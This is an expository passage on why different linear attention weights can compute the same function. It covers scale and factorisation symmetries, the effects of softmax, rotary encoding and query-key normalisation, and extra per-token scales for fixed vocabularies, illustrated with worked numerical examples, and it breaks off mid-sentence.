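# Non-identifiability of linear attention: why different weights compute the same function

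## What a linear attention layer computes and when its weights are unique

Linear attention is a simplified form of attention, the operation that transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use to combine information from different parts of their input. A linear attention layer's weights are matrices of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them give exactly the same output on every input. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable because they cannot be determined even from complete knowledge of what the layer computes. When a layer is trained on a task for which a correct setting is already known, it can therefore fit the data perfectly and still end up with matrices that look nothing like the known ones.

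### From tokens to outputs

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, but they can be positions on a grid or variants of a gene in more abstract tasks. An embedding turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors of L tokens form the rows of an L × d matrix X, and xᵢ is the row for token i.

Attention multiplies each token's row xᵢ by three weight matrices to get a query xᵢW_Q, a key xᵢW_K and a value xᵢW. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score, which sets how much token j's value counts in the output at position i. In linear attention, that output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its score.

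The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, because the score equals xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ. A single score matrix C = W_Q W_Kᵀ can therefore stand in for both. (Many papers also divide the scores by a constant, which C can absorb.) With C and the value matrix W, the whole layer is

(X C Xᵀ) X W

where X C Xᵀ is the L-by-L table of scores and X W is the list of values. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, write it in this form. Others put the tokens in columns, which transposes everything: the layer V X Xᵀ A X that Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) study in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* is the same object with C = Aᵀ and W = Vᵀ.

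A small case shows the arithmetic. Take two tokens in two dimensions, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 2). Let C have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let W have the rows (1, 0) and (1, −1). For the output at the first position:

- x₁C = (2, 1), so the score of token 1 is (2, 1)·(1, 0) = 2 and the score of token 2 is (2, 1)·(1, 2) = 4.
- The values are x₁W = (1, 0) and x₂W = (3, −2).
- The output is 2·(1, 0) + 4·(3, −2) = (14, −8).

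At the second position the scores are 2 and 8, and the output is (26, −16).

Despite its name, the layer is cubic in its input. X occurs three times in the formula, so doubling every token multiplies the output by eight. "Linear" refers to the amount of computation, which depends on how the layer processes the scores.

### What changes without the softmax

Ordinary attention first applies a softmax to each row of the score table. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the results are positive and add up to one. In the example, the scores 2 and 4 become roughly 0.12 and 0.88, and the output at the first position is (2.76, −1.76), a weighted average of the two values.

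To do this, softmax attention must compute all L² scores. Linear attention can skip the table because matrix products can be regrouped: (X C Xᵀ) X W = X C (Xᵀ X) W. The matrix XᵀX is d × d regardless of sequence length. In the example, its rows are (2, 2) and (2, 4). Multiplying x₁C = (2, 1) by it gives (6, 8), and multiplying that by W gives (14, −8), as before. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to L instead of L².

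Theorists drop the softmax for a different reason: without it, every output number is a polynomial. Each term is a product of one entry of C, one entry of W and three entries of X. Henry and colleagues can therefore use algebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial equations. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (Yau et al., 2024) turns training such layers into ordinary linear regression on cubic features of the input.

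Results about such a simplified layer may not carry over to real transformers. In response to this concern, Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier findings. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Ahn and colleagues (2023) showed that linear attention layers can carry out steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, on examples given in the input. In 2024 Ahn and colleagues reported that small linear models reproduce several difficulties of training full transformers, such as heavy-tailed noise in the gradients. These findings are good evidence about how the two kinds of layer learn, but weaker evidence about which weights are interchangeable, because the softmax changes that. If we double C and halve W in the example, the linear layer still outputs (14, −8), while the softmax layer's output moves from (2.76, −1.76) to (1.48, −0.98). Henry (2026), in a talk titled *On the Identifiability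 of Transformer Self-Attention*, made the general point that linear attention has continuous families of weights with the same input–output map, and that the softmax normalisation breaks symmetries.

Some released models use layers related to the linear layer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are of a similar type, Gated DeltaNet (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) classes Kimi Delta Attention as linear attention, and its memory has a fixed size, like XᵀX. But old content in that memory decays, and for each new token the layer writes only the difference between the new value and the one already stored under that key, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026),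 the report on another model of this kind, explains. Because of these differences, a theorem about (X C Xᵀ) X W does not automatically hold for these layers.

### Training loss and ground-truth weights

Training starts from examples: inputs X⁽¹⁾, …, X⁽ᴮ⁾ with desired outputs Y⁽¹⁾, …, Y⁽ᴮ⁾. The training loss measures how badly a given setting of the weights fits them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use the mean squared error,

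loss(C, W) = (1/B) Σₙ ‖(X⁽ⁿ⁾ C X⁽ⁿ⁾ᵀ) X⁽ⁿ⁾ W − Y⁽ⁿ⁾‖²

which is the squared distance between actual and desired output, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest loss that any setting can reach. The loss cannot be negative, so a setting that reproduces every example exactly, with loss zero, is always a global minimum. If the outputs contain random noise, the lowest reachable loss is usually above zero.

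To test whether training recovers the "right" weights, researchers need ground-truth weights to compare with. In one experiment, Yau and colleagues drew the weights of a linear attention layer at random, ran the layer to produce outputs, and trained new models on the resulting data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead started with a task and worked out by hand a C and a W that solve it. In both cases, the ground truth has zero loss on noise-free data, so it is a global minimum, but it may not be the only one.

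### Two weights and one product

The smallest model with this problem is y = a·b·x, with one input x, one output y and two weights. Suppose that the ground truth is a = 2 and b = 3, so that all examples obey y = 6x. The model's error on an example is (ab − 6)x, and the training loss is therefore

loss(a, b) = m·(ab − 6)²

where m is the average of x² over the examples. As long as some x differs from zero, the loss is zero exactly where ab = 6. The global minima form a curve, a hyperbola with two branches, which runs through (2, 3), (1, 6), (12, ½) and (−2, −3). More data cannot single out a point on it. Every prediction depends on a and b through their product alone, so a million further examples would change m and leave the curve where it is. The data determine a·b and say nothing about a or b.

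Two settings of the weights are equivalent if they give the same output on every allowed input, and all the settings equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence set. Mathematical papers, including the one by Henry and colleagues, call this set a fibre. Here the equivalence set of (2, 3) is the hyperbola ab = 6. Every other nonzero product also gives a hyperbola. When the product is zero, y = 0 for all x, and the equivalence set is the two crossing lines a = 0 and b = 0. The product ab is an invariant quantity, which means it is the same for all equivalent weights.

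As Henry and colleagues point out, the loss is constant along an equivalence set whatever the dataset, so minima of this kind belong to continuous flat sets rather than being isolated points. The gradient of the loss is always at right angles to the equivalence sets. At (1, 4), for example, the loss falls fastest in the direction (4, 1), while the curve ab = 4 runs in the direction (1, −4). Gradient descent with very small steps therefore crosses the curves of constant ab until it reaches ab = 6, and its endpoint depends on where it started. From (1, 4) it ends near (1.45, 4.14), and from (4, 1) it ends near (4.14, 1.45). Both endpoints fit the data perfectly, but neither is the ground truth.

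When tokens have a single dimension, a linear attention layer has the same form as the toy model a·b·x. C and W are then single numbers c and w, and the layer's output at position i is c·w·xᵢ·(x₁² + … + x_L²). Here c and w correspond to a and b, and xᵢ·(x₁² + … + x_L²) takes the place of x. In higher dimensions, every term of the output still contains one entry of C times one entry of W, which is why doubling C and halving W did not change the output in the example above.

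### Two questions under one name

"Are the weights identifiable?" can mean two different things, and the literature uses the same word for both.

The layer's function determines its weights if someone who knew the exact output for every possible input could work out C and W. Henry and colleagues use "identifiability" in this sense, for the problem of describing all the weights that correspond to the same function. This problem does not involve data. For y = a·b·x, the function does not determine a and b.

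The other question is whether the data determine the function. A training set covers only some inputs, so two settings of the weights that both minimize the training loss might disagree on other inputs. Yau and colleagues call a model identifiable with respect to a dataset if all global minima of the training loss compute the same function on all inputs, and they give a condition on the dataset that guarantees this. By their definition, y = a·b·x is identifiable from a single noise-free example with x ≠ 0, because that example determines the product ab and therefore the whole function, even though a and b remain unknown. They state that models with very different weights can compute the same function, and they mention the opposite scaling of two matrices as a simple cause.

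Four small models show that neither answer determines the other. In these models, a, b, p and q are weights, and the data contain no noise.

| Model | Training inputs | Does the function fix the weights? | Do the data fix the function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = p·x | one x ≠ 0 | yes | yes |
| y = a·b·x | one x ≠ 0 | no | yes |
| y = p·x₁ + q·x₂ | only inputs with x₁ = x₂ | yes | no |
| y = a·b·x₁ + q·x₂ | only inputs with x₁ = x₂ | no | no |

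In the third row, the examples determine only the sum p + q. For instance, p = 1, q = 5 and p = 4, q = 2 both fit the training data perfectly, but they give different outputs, 1 and 4, for the input (1, 0). More varied data would remove this ambiguity, but no data would remove the one in the second row.

Both questions also depend on which inputs are possible, because restricting the inputs can make more weights equivalent. If x can be any number, the function y = p·x + q·x² determines both p and q. If x can only be 0 or 1, then x² = x, and the function determines only p + q. More training data would not help, because there are no other inputs to collect.

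### A layer that generalised with unexpected weights

Ustaomeroglu and Qu encountered non-identifiability in an experiment meant to confirm their theory. They trained a linear attention layer to predict the penalties of agents that collide on a grid, a task for which they had already designed exact weights. The trained layer had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on new examples, including sequences much shorter and longer than those in training. By that test, the data had determined the function. Yet they report that the learned weights "do not overlap" with the designed ones and are hard to interpret.

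The freedom in y = a·b·x explains at most part of this. Multiplying C by a number and dividing W by it changes the size of the entries but keeps their pattern. In the version of the task with the clearest mismatch, the designed C was diagonal, so any rescaled copy would also be diagonal and just as easy to recognise. The layer must have had other ways to change its weights without changing its output. The inputs may be one source of this freedom. The tokens in this task were positions on a finite grid, so the layer had to be right only on a short list of vectors and could do anything on the rest.

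## Weight changes that leave a single head the same on every input

The collision experiment confined the tokens to positions on a grid. This section lets tokens be any real vectors and considers one attention head, which is a single copy of the layer with its own C and W. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn proved that, in this setting, a short list covers all the weight changes that preserve the head's output.

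### Trading scale between scores and values

Multiplying C by any nonzero number λ and dividing W by λ leaves the head's output unchanged. Every score is multiplied by λ and every value is divided by λ, so the product of each score and value stays the same. The earlier example of doubling C and halving W is the case λ = 2.

λ can also be negative. With λ = −1, the scores 2 and 4 in the two-token example become −2 and −4, and the values change sign as well. The sign of a score in linear attention therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the sign of W. Ratios between scores do have meaning: token 2 has twice the score of token 1 under every choice of λ.

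### Factoring the score matrix

A head usually stores C as two matrices, W_Q and W_K, each of size d × a. The number a is the head's inner width, the length of its queries and keys. Take any invertible a × a matrix G and make the replacements

W_Q → W_Q G,  W_K → W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ.

The new score matrix is W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. G and its inverse cancel, which leaves C.

In the example, the matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) is the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K, where W_Q is the identity and W_K has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). If G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new W_Q equals G and the new W_K has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). This changes token 2's query from (1, 2) to (1, 3) and its key from (4, 2) to (2, 2), but its score with itself is still 8.

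The replacement does change the angles between keys: the cosine of the angle between the keys of tokens 1 and 2 falls from 0.89 to 0.71. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining a head's computation by quantities that differ between equivalent weights. They accept that such angles are facts about one trained set of weights, but want to see them recur across training runs before anyone draws broader conclusions from them.

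If C has rank a, the highest rank that a product of this form can have, then G accounts for all the freedom in the factorisation, as Henry and colleagues prove in a lemma. The columns of W_Q are a basis of the column space of C. The columns of any other valid query matrix are also a basis of that space, so exactly one invertible G turns W_Q into that matrix, and the equation for C then determines the new key matrix. If C has lower rank, there is more freedom. For example, if one column of W_Q is zero, the matching column of W_K can contain anything.

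### Why nothing else is free

Theorem 3.2 of Henry and colleagues describes every pair (C′, W′) that computes the same function as a given pair (C, W), provided that sequences have at least two tokens:

- If the function is zero for every input, the equivalent pairs are those with C′ = 0 or W′ = 0.
- If C and W both have rank one, the equivalent pairs are the rescalings (λC, W/λ) and the rescalings of one further pair, in which the key direction and the value direction have changed places.
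- In all other cases, the equivalent pairs are the rescalings (λC, W/λ) and nothing else.

The proof compares two cubic polynomials. If two layers agree on all real inputs, their outputs are the same polynomial, so they must agree term by term. With two tokens, the output at the first position is

(x₁ C x₁ᵀ) x₁W + (x₁ C x₂ᵀ) x₂W.

The second term is the output's dependence on x₂. We can isolate it by running the layer once with x₂ and once with a zero vector in its place, then subtracting the second output from the first. In the example this gives (14, −8) − (2, 0) = (12, −8).

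Now let x₁ pick out one row of C. Write c_m for row m of C, w_n for column n of W, and y for x₂. Output n of the isolated term is then

(c_m · y)(w_n · y),

a product of two linear expressions in y. Knowing the layer's function means knowing this product for every row m and every column n. In the example there are four of them:

| | w₁ = (1, 1) | w₂ = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ = (2, 1) | (2y₁ + y₂)(y₁ + y₂) | −(2y₁ + y₂)y₂ |
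| c₂ = (0, 1) | y₂(y₁ + y₂) | −y₂² |

Someone who knows only the function sees these products multiplied out, for instance 2y₁² + 3y₁y₂ + y₂² for the top left entry. Polynomials factor uniquely, so that entry has the factors 2y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + y₂ up to constants. This entry alone doesn't show which factor comes from C and which from W, but comparing it with the entry below does. Both entries use the same column w₁, and the only factor they share is y₁ + y₂, so that factor belongs to W.

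The same reasoning works whenever C has rank two or more. Such a C has two rows, c₁ and c₂, that are not multiples of each other. Let w_n be any nonzero column of W, and let w′_n be the matching column of an equivalent layer. The product with c₁ implies that w′_n is a multiple of w_n or c₁, and the product with c₂ implies that it is a multiple of w_n or c₂. It cannot be a multiple of both c₁ and c₂, so it is a multiple of w_n. Every row of C′ must then be a multiple of the matching row of C. These multiples must cancel for every pair of row and column, so C′ = λC and W′ = W/λ for a single nonzero number λ. If W has rank two or more, the same argument works with rows and columns exchanged.

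Henry and colleagues begin with the other term, which contains only x₁, and use the claim that x₁ C x₁ᵀ cannot be factored if C has rank above one. That claim fails, for example, when C has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), because x₁ C x₁ᵀ is then zero for every x₁ and the term provides no information. The theorem still holds because the comparison with two different tokens, which they make next, is enough by itself. The same exception explains why the theorem needs sequences of at least two tokens. In a one-token sequence, the token attends only to itself, so we could add any multiple of the matrix above to C without changing the output.

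### How many weights are redundant

A head with separate query and key matrices has 2ad + dd′ weights, where d′ is the number of outputs per token. The functions it can compute form a set of lower dimension, where dimension means the number of independent directions in which the function can vary. By Corollary 3.3 of Henry and colleagues, this dimension is

2ad + dd′ − a² − 1  if a ≤ d,
d² + dd′ − 1  otherwise.

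In the first case, a² is the number of entries in G, and the 1 is for λ. The corollary assumes at least two tokens, at least two input dimensions, and either at least two outputs or an inner width of at least two.

When d = d′ = a = 2, the head has 12 weights, but the set of functions it can compute has only 7 dimensions. Four of the five redundant dimensions come from G, because W_Q and W_K have eight entries in total, while C has only four. The fifth comes from λ. In a more realistic head with d = d′ = 512 and a = 64, 4,097 of the 327,680 weights are redundant, or about 1.3%. If the inner width were also 512, a third of the weights would be redundant.

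Of the query and key weights, the redundant share is a²/(2ad) = a/(2d), which is one half if a = d and 1/(2H) if a model divides its d dimensions among H heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, suggests that models with several heads may do well partly because more of their weights affect the output. He adds that this is surely not the only reason, because several heads also compute different functions than one wide head does.

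Although only 1.3% of the larger head's dimensions are redundant, changing G can alter every entry of W_Q and W_K, so two equivalent heads can look very different. G does not explain the unexpected matrices in the collision experiment, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared C and W directly. If inputs were unrestricted, Theorem 3.2 would allow only λ to vary for a diagonal C of rank two or more, so the rest of that layer's freedom must come from its fixed token vocabulary.

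### When the key and value directions change places

A matrix of rank one is a column times a row. If both matrices have rank one, we can write C = q kᵀ and W = v hᵀ with four column vectors q, k, v and h. The output at position i is then

(xᵢ·q) · Σⱼ (xⱼ·k)(xⱼ·v) · hᵀ.

Here xⱼ·k sets how much token j counts, and xⱼ·v is the number it contributes. The output depends only on their product, so swapping k and v leaves it unchanged. The swap gives the new matrices C = q vᵀ and W = k hᵀ, which are not a rescaling of the old pair unless k and v are parallel. Someone who interprets k as the feature that selects a token and v as the feature the head reads from it could therefore have the two reversed and still predict every output correctly.

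Randomly drawn matrices almost never have rank one if they could have a higher rank. But in a head with a = 1 and a single output, the rank can't be higher than one, and weights designed to select tokens by one direction and read them along another have rank one by construction. Training may also come close to such weights. Henry and colleagues show that the set of functions is singular, meaning not smooth, exactly where C and W both have rank one or where either is zero. According to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, training often ends at singular points. Henry and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for low-rank solutions and did not test it on trained heads.

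If k and v are equal, some further weight changes leave the function almost, but not exactly, the same. For any direction p, replacing k with k + εp and v with k − εp changes the product from (y·k)² to (y·k)² − ε²(y·p)². A small step of size ε therefore changes the function only by an amount of order ε², so the loss is nearly flat in many directions around such weights.

One example is single-location regression, a task studied in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025). Each input is a sequence of L random tokens, and the label depends on only one of them, at a hidden position. A hidden direction k* helps identify that token. In one version of the task, the token has an added shift along k*. In another, when the signal is strong, it is the token with the largest dot product with k*. The label is that token's dot product with a second hidden direction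 v*, apart from constants and noise.

Their model has one key vector k and one value vector v. It has no query vector, because the task does not need one. Its prediction is

Σⱼ σ(xⱼ·k) (xⱼ·v),

again apart from constants, where the activation σ turns the dot products with k into attention weights. With σ(s) = s this is the rank-one head above, and k and v are interchangeable. The model with k = k* and v = v* makes the same prediction on every input as the model with k = v* and v = k*. A researcher who compared the learned k with k* could find no overlap at all in a model that does the task as well as this architecture can.

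Duranthon and colleagues used σ(s) = 1 + s instead of σ(s) = s for their linear model. The added constant adds the sum of all xⱼ·v to the prediction. This sum depends on v but not on k, so k and v are no longer interchangeable, and the scale of v is no longer free. They also avoided σ(s) = s because its gradient at a random starting point has, to leading order, no component towards k* or v*, which makes training slow to start.

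Duranthon and colleagues started the optimisation with k along v* and v along k*, for sequences of ten tokens. At every positive signal strength and in both versions of the task, they found a mismatched minimum near this swapped arrangement as well as the matched one. This held for their linear activation, for softmax and for two other nonlinear activations. The mismatched minimum always had the higher expected error on new examples. With these activations, the swap therefore no longer gives an exactly equivalent solution, but there is a worse local minimum nearby where training could in principle get stuck. Training did not get stuck there when they started close to a typical random initialisation. In at least twenty runs per setting, k ended up with no overlap with v*, and v ended up with no overlap with k*.

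For the linear activation, we can calculate how much the swap raises the error. We assume that the labels are noise-free and that the relevant token is the one with the largest dot product with k*. The expected maximum of L standard normal numbers, M, is about 1.54 for L = 10. On a scale where always predicting zero has error 1, the formula that Duranthon and colleagues derive for the matched minimum gives an error of 1 − (1 + M²)/L, or 0.66 for L = 10. With k along v* and v along k*, the error stays above 1 − M²/L, or 0.76, whatever the lengths of the two vectors. The added constant now contributes a sum of the xⱼ·k*, which is unrelated to the label, and the model can at best make this sum small.

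### What softmax removes

Softmax attention has neither the scale freedom nor the swap of k and v. By Theorem 3.9 of Henry and colleagues, the function of a softmax head with at least two tokens determines both C and W exactly, unless its output is always zero, in which case W is zero and C can be anything.

The proof amounts to three experiments on the head. In the first, all tokens are equal. The attention weights add up to one, so the output is x₁W, and varying x₁ determines W. In the running example, two copies of (1, 0) give the output (1, 0), which is the first row of W.

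Next, we set every token except x₁ to zero. A zero token has score 0 and value 0, so it takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. With x₁ = (1, 0) and one zero token, the score of 2 gives x₁ an attention weight of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and the output is (0.88, 0). Since W is already known, we can work back from 0.88 to the score. This gives x₁ C x₁ᵀ for every x₁. Finally, setting all tokens except the first to some other vector x₂ gives x₁ C x₂ᵀ and therefore all of C. The proof also works if the exponential is replaced by any positive one-to-one function that equals 1 at zero, followed by normalisation.

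The freedom in factoring C remains with softmax, because softmax acts on the scores and G doesn't change them. Many models also split W into a value matrix and an output matrix, and multiplying one by a second invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves W unchanged. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, for weights of full rank, a softmax head has no freedom beyond these two. Bias terms can add more. For example, adding a constant vector to every key shifts all scores in a row by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. Morrow likewise shows that some bias terms in softmax attention have no effect.

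### How rotary encoding and normalisation restrict the queries and keys

The attention formula used so far ignores the order of the tokens. Many current language models supply it with rotary position encoding, which groups the a coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. The score between positions m and n becomes

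x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where the rotation R depends on the distance m − n. Now R stands between G and its inverse, and the two cancel for every distance only if G R = R G for all these rotations. The G of the earlier example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), fails this condition. It tilts the plane, and tilting before a rotation gives a different result from tilting after it.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, work out which matrices G satisfy this condition. G must act on each pair of coordinates separately, and within a pair it can only rotate and scale uniformly. Each pair therefore has one angle and one scaling factor, so G is set by *a* numbers instead of *a*². They also prove that, if the weights have full rank and the score matrices are nonzero, no other change to the query and key weights leaves the head the same on every input. An older way of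 encoding position, which adds a vector to each token before the attention layer, does not restrict G.

The remaining freedom is small but still affects what one can infer from a head. Yao and colleagues point out that the lengths of keys and the angles between them still differ between equivalent weights, because each pair can have its own stretching factor. For example, one can multiply W_Q by c and divide W_K by c. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the gradients for the two matrices then scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change although the model's function does not. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision, does not rotate queries and keys because one angle per pair gives too little freedom to be useful.

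Tran and colleagues think rotary encoding succeeds partly because fewer weight changes leave a head the same, so the same number of weights can express more functions. This is a weak explanation because, in the head with d = 512 and a = 64, rotary encoding frees only 4,032 dimensions, about 1.2% of the weights.

Some models rotate only part of each query and key. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), the full-attention layers of Google's Gemma 4 rotate only the first quarter of the pairs. Rotary encoding does not restrict G on the other three quarters.

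Query–key normalisation divides each query and each key by its own length before the dot product, to keep scores from growing too large. According to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), a longer query normally makes attention more selective, but normalisation removes much of the information in the query's length.

Dividing queries and keys by their lengths also means that C no longer determines the scores, because those lengths depend on W_Q and W_K separately. In the running example, both factorisations of C gave token 2 a score of 8 with itself. After the division, the scores are 0.80 and 0.89, so two heads with the same C and the same W can compute different functions.

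A change keeps every normalised score only if it preserves the angle between each query and each key. Rotating or reflecting queries and keys together does this, as does multiplying W_Q by one positive number and W_K by another. The two numbers need not cancel, since normalisation removes both. Implementations add a tiny constant to the length to avoid division by zero, and rescaling preserves the scores exactly only without that constant. If W_Q and W_K have rank a, no other changes preserve the scores.

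Many implementations then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, as in the formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026). When the gains are unequal, a general rotation no longer leaves the head unchanged. If the products of query gain and key gain all differ in size, the only rotations and reflections that still work are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, with the gains reordered to match. The gains themselves can also change without affecting the head, because a larger query gain can offset a smaller key gain in the same coordinate.

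For the head with d = d′ = 512 and a = 64, these rules give the following numbers of redundant dimensions, with W stored as a single matrix and no learned gains:

| Type of head | What can change | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | λ and any invertible G | 4,097 |
| Softmax | any invertible G | 4,096 |
| Softmax, a quarter of the pairs rotary | rotation and stretching in 8 pairs, any invertible matrix on the other 48 coordinates | 2,320 |
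| Softmax, normalised queries and keys | one shared rotation or reflection, two rescalings | 2,018 |
| Softmax, fully rotary | rotation and stretching in each of 32 pairs | 64 |
| Softmax, fully rotary and normalised | rotation in each of 32 pairs, two rescalings | 34 |

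## Extra freedom when tokens come from a fixed vocabulary

Henry and colleagues proved that a linear head that accepts every real vector as a token normally has a single free scale λ, apart from the freedom in factoring C. Many tasks use a finite list of tokens instead, such as the positions on a grid. If this vocabulary has n items, the same head can have n free scales, one for each item.

### The interacting-entities model

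Ustaomeroglu and Qu treat each token as an entity that affects the others in its sequence. A number f(μ, ν) measures how strongly item ν of the vocabulary affects item μ, and a vector w(ν) describes how that influence appears in the output. If tⱼ is the item at position j, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(tᵢ, tⱼ) · w(tⱼ).

In one of their examples, the entities are alleles, which are variants of a gene. f(μ, ν) is 1 if allele ν activates allele μ and 0 otherwise, and w(ν) is the size of the contribution. In the collision task, f depends on the relative position of two agents.

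In the model, effects add up. Two copies of ν have twice the effect of one, and a third entity cannot change ν's effect on μ. For interactions among three or more entities, Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose a different module, HyperAttention. The direction of ν's influence, w(ν), is also the same for every recipient. This restricts the model only if there are several outputs, because with one output w(ν) is a single number and f can produce any table of pair effects.

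Their Theorem 3.1 shows that one linear attention layer can exactly represent every function of this form if the embedding has n dimensions, and that no smaller embedding is enough for all of them. An n-dimensional embedding is enough because it can give each item its own coordinate. Item 2 of a three-item vocabulary, for example, becomes the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0). The score between items μ and ν is then the entry C(μ, ν), and the value of ν is row ν of W. Setting C(μ, ν) = f(μ, ν) and row ν of W to w(ν) gives the required function.

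Fewer dimensions can fail because they limit the rank of the score table. If each item affects only copies of itself, with strength one, and there is one output, the table of pair effects is the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. If the rows of a matrix E are the layer's d-dimensional embeddings, the score table is E C Eᵀ, which has rank at most d. Multiplying its columns by the items' values cannot raise the rank, so the layer needs d ≥ n to represent this function exactly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu add that lower-dimensional embeddings can still represent such functions approximately if the vectors are close to orthogonal.

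The layer uses the same C and W at every pair of positions, so the number of weights is of order n² regardless of sequence length. By Theorem 3.2 of the same paper, a linear fully connected network needs at least on the order of L²n² weights for sequences of length L, which is about 400 times as many for sequences of 20 tokens.

### The function fixes only the pair-effect table

With one-hot tokens, the matrix XᵀX is diagonal, and its ν-th diagonal entry is the number of times that item ν occurs in the sequence. Call this count s(ν). The regrouped formula X C (XᵀX) W then gives, for output k at any position that holds item μ,

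Σ_ν s(ν) · C(μ, ν) · W(ν, k).

Ustaomeroglu and Qu derive the same expression in their appendix. C and W enter it only through the products

T(μ, ν, k) = C(μ, ν) · W(ν, k),

which make up the pair-effect table. Each entry is the amount that one copy of ν adds to output k of μ.

Two settings of the weights compute the same function exactly when they have the same table. The outputs on all sequences of a single length L are enough to determine the table, provided that L is at least two. In a sequence of L copies of μ, output k is L·T(μ, μ, k), which determines the effect of μ on itself. Replacing one copy with ν changes the output at the remaining copies by T(μ, ν, k) − T(μ, μ, k), which determines the effect of ν on μ. The outputs at length L therefore determine the whole table, and with it the outputs at every other length. A training set may contain too few of these sequences to determine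 the table, but no training set could provide more information about the weights than the table does.

### One scale for each vocabulary item

Every product that contains an entry from column ν of C also contains an entry from row ν of W. We can therefore choose a nonzero number λ(ν) separately for each item ν, multiply column ν of C by it, and divide row ν of W by it without changing the table. For a head with separate queries and keys, this multiplies the key of item ν by λ(ν) and divides its value by λ(ν).

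The table entries for item ν form the matrix product of column ν of C and row ν of W. If ν has any effect, this product is nonzero, so it determines the column and row up to one number, which multiplies the column and divides the row. λ(ν) is therefore the only freedom in that column and row.

The freedom is different for a token ν that has no effect on the output. If row ν of W is zero, every entry in column ν of C is arbitrary, because the layer multiplies it by zero. A trained layer can therefore have very large scores for such a token. If column ν of C is zero instead, row ν of W is arbitrary. An allele that activates no other allele could be stored either way. This is the case ab = 0 of the toy model y = a·b·x.

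Here are two settings for a vocabulary of three one-hot tokens and one output. Applying λ(1) = 2, λ(2) = −1 and λ(3) = ½ to the first gives the second.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of token 1 for tokens 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, −2, 0 |
| Scores of token 2 for tokens 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, −1, 2 |
| Scores of token 3 for tokens 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 1 |
| Values of tokens 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −2 |

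Both settings have the pair-effect table with rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, −4) and (4, 0, −2). On the sequence 1, 2, 2, the output at token 1 is

- 1·2 + 2·1 + 2·1 = 6 in the first setting,
- 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) + (−2)·(−1) = 6 in the second.

The output at each copy of token 2 is 2 in both settings. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, the three outputs are 4, −3 and 2 in both.

Token 1's score for token 2 is its highest in the first setting and its lowest in the second. The order of scores within a row therefore has no meaning here, although people usually read a score matrix by looking along a row for the tokens that get the most attention. Ratios within a column do have meaning. For example, token 3's score for token 1 is twice token 1's score for itself in every equivalent setting, including these two.

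With a single output, any list of nonzero numbers can replace a list of nonzero values if the columns of C change to match. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use this in their proof that training converges. They multiply each column of the ground-truth C by the ratio of the corresponding item's true value to its current value, which gives a score matrix that fits the data perfectly without any change to W. The ratio is defined only if the current value is nonzero.

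The free scales are a small part of the weights, but they can change every nonzero entry of C and W. For n one-hot tokens and d′ outputs, the two matrices have n² + nd′ entries in total, and n redundant dimensions if every item has some effect. The head with d = d′ = 512 and an inner width of 64 has 4,608 redundant dimensions for a vocabulary of 512 one-hot tokens, compared with 4,097 for arbitrary real tokens.

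This ambiguity need not make the pair effects hard to learn. In *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models in which tokens interact through a weight matrix followed by an unknown nonlinear function. Different combinations of matrix and function can give the same interaction, so the data may not determine either one separately. They proved that the best achievable error for the interaction still shrinks as M^(−2β/(2β+1)), where M is the number of samples and β measures how smooth the nonlinear function is. For β = 2, a thousand times as many samples reduce the error by a factor of about 250. The rate does not depend on the number of tokens. It also does not depend on the embedding dimension or the rank of the matrix, as long as their product is small enough for the sample size.

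### Why real-valued tokens remove the extra scales

Arbitrary real tokens rule out separate scales because they can mix several embedding directions in one vector. In the two-dimensional running example, the effect of a token y on the first output of the token (1, 0) was

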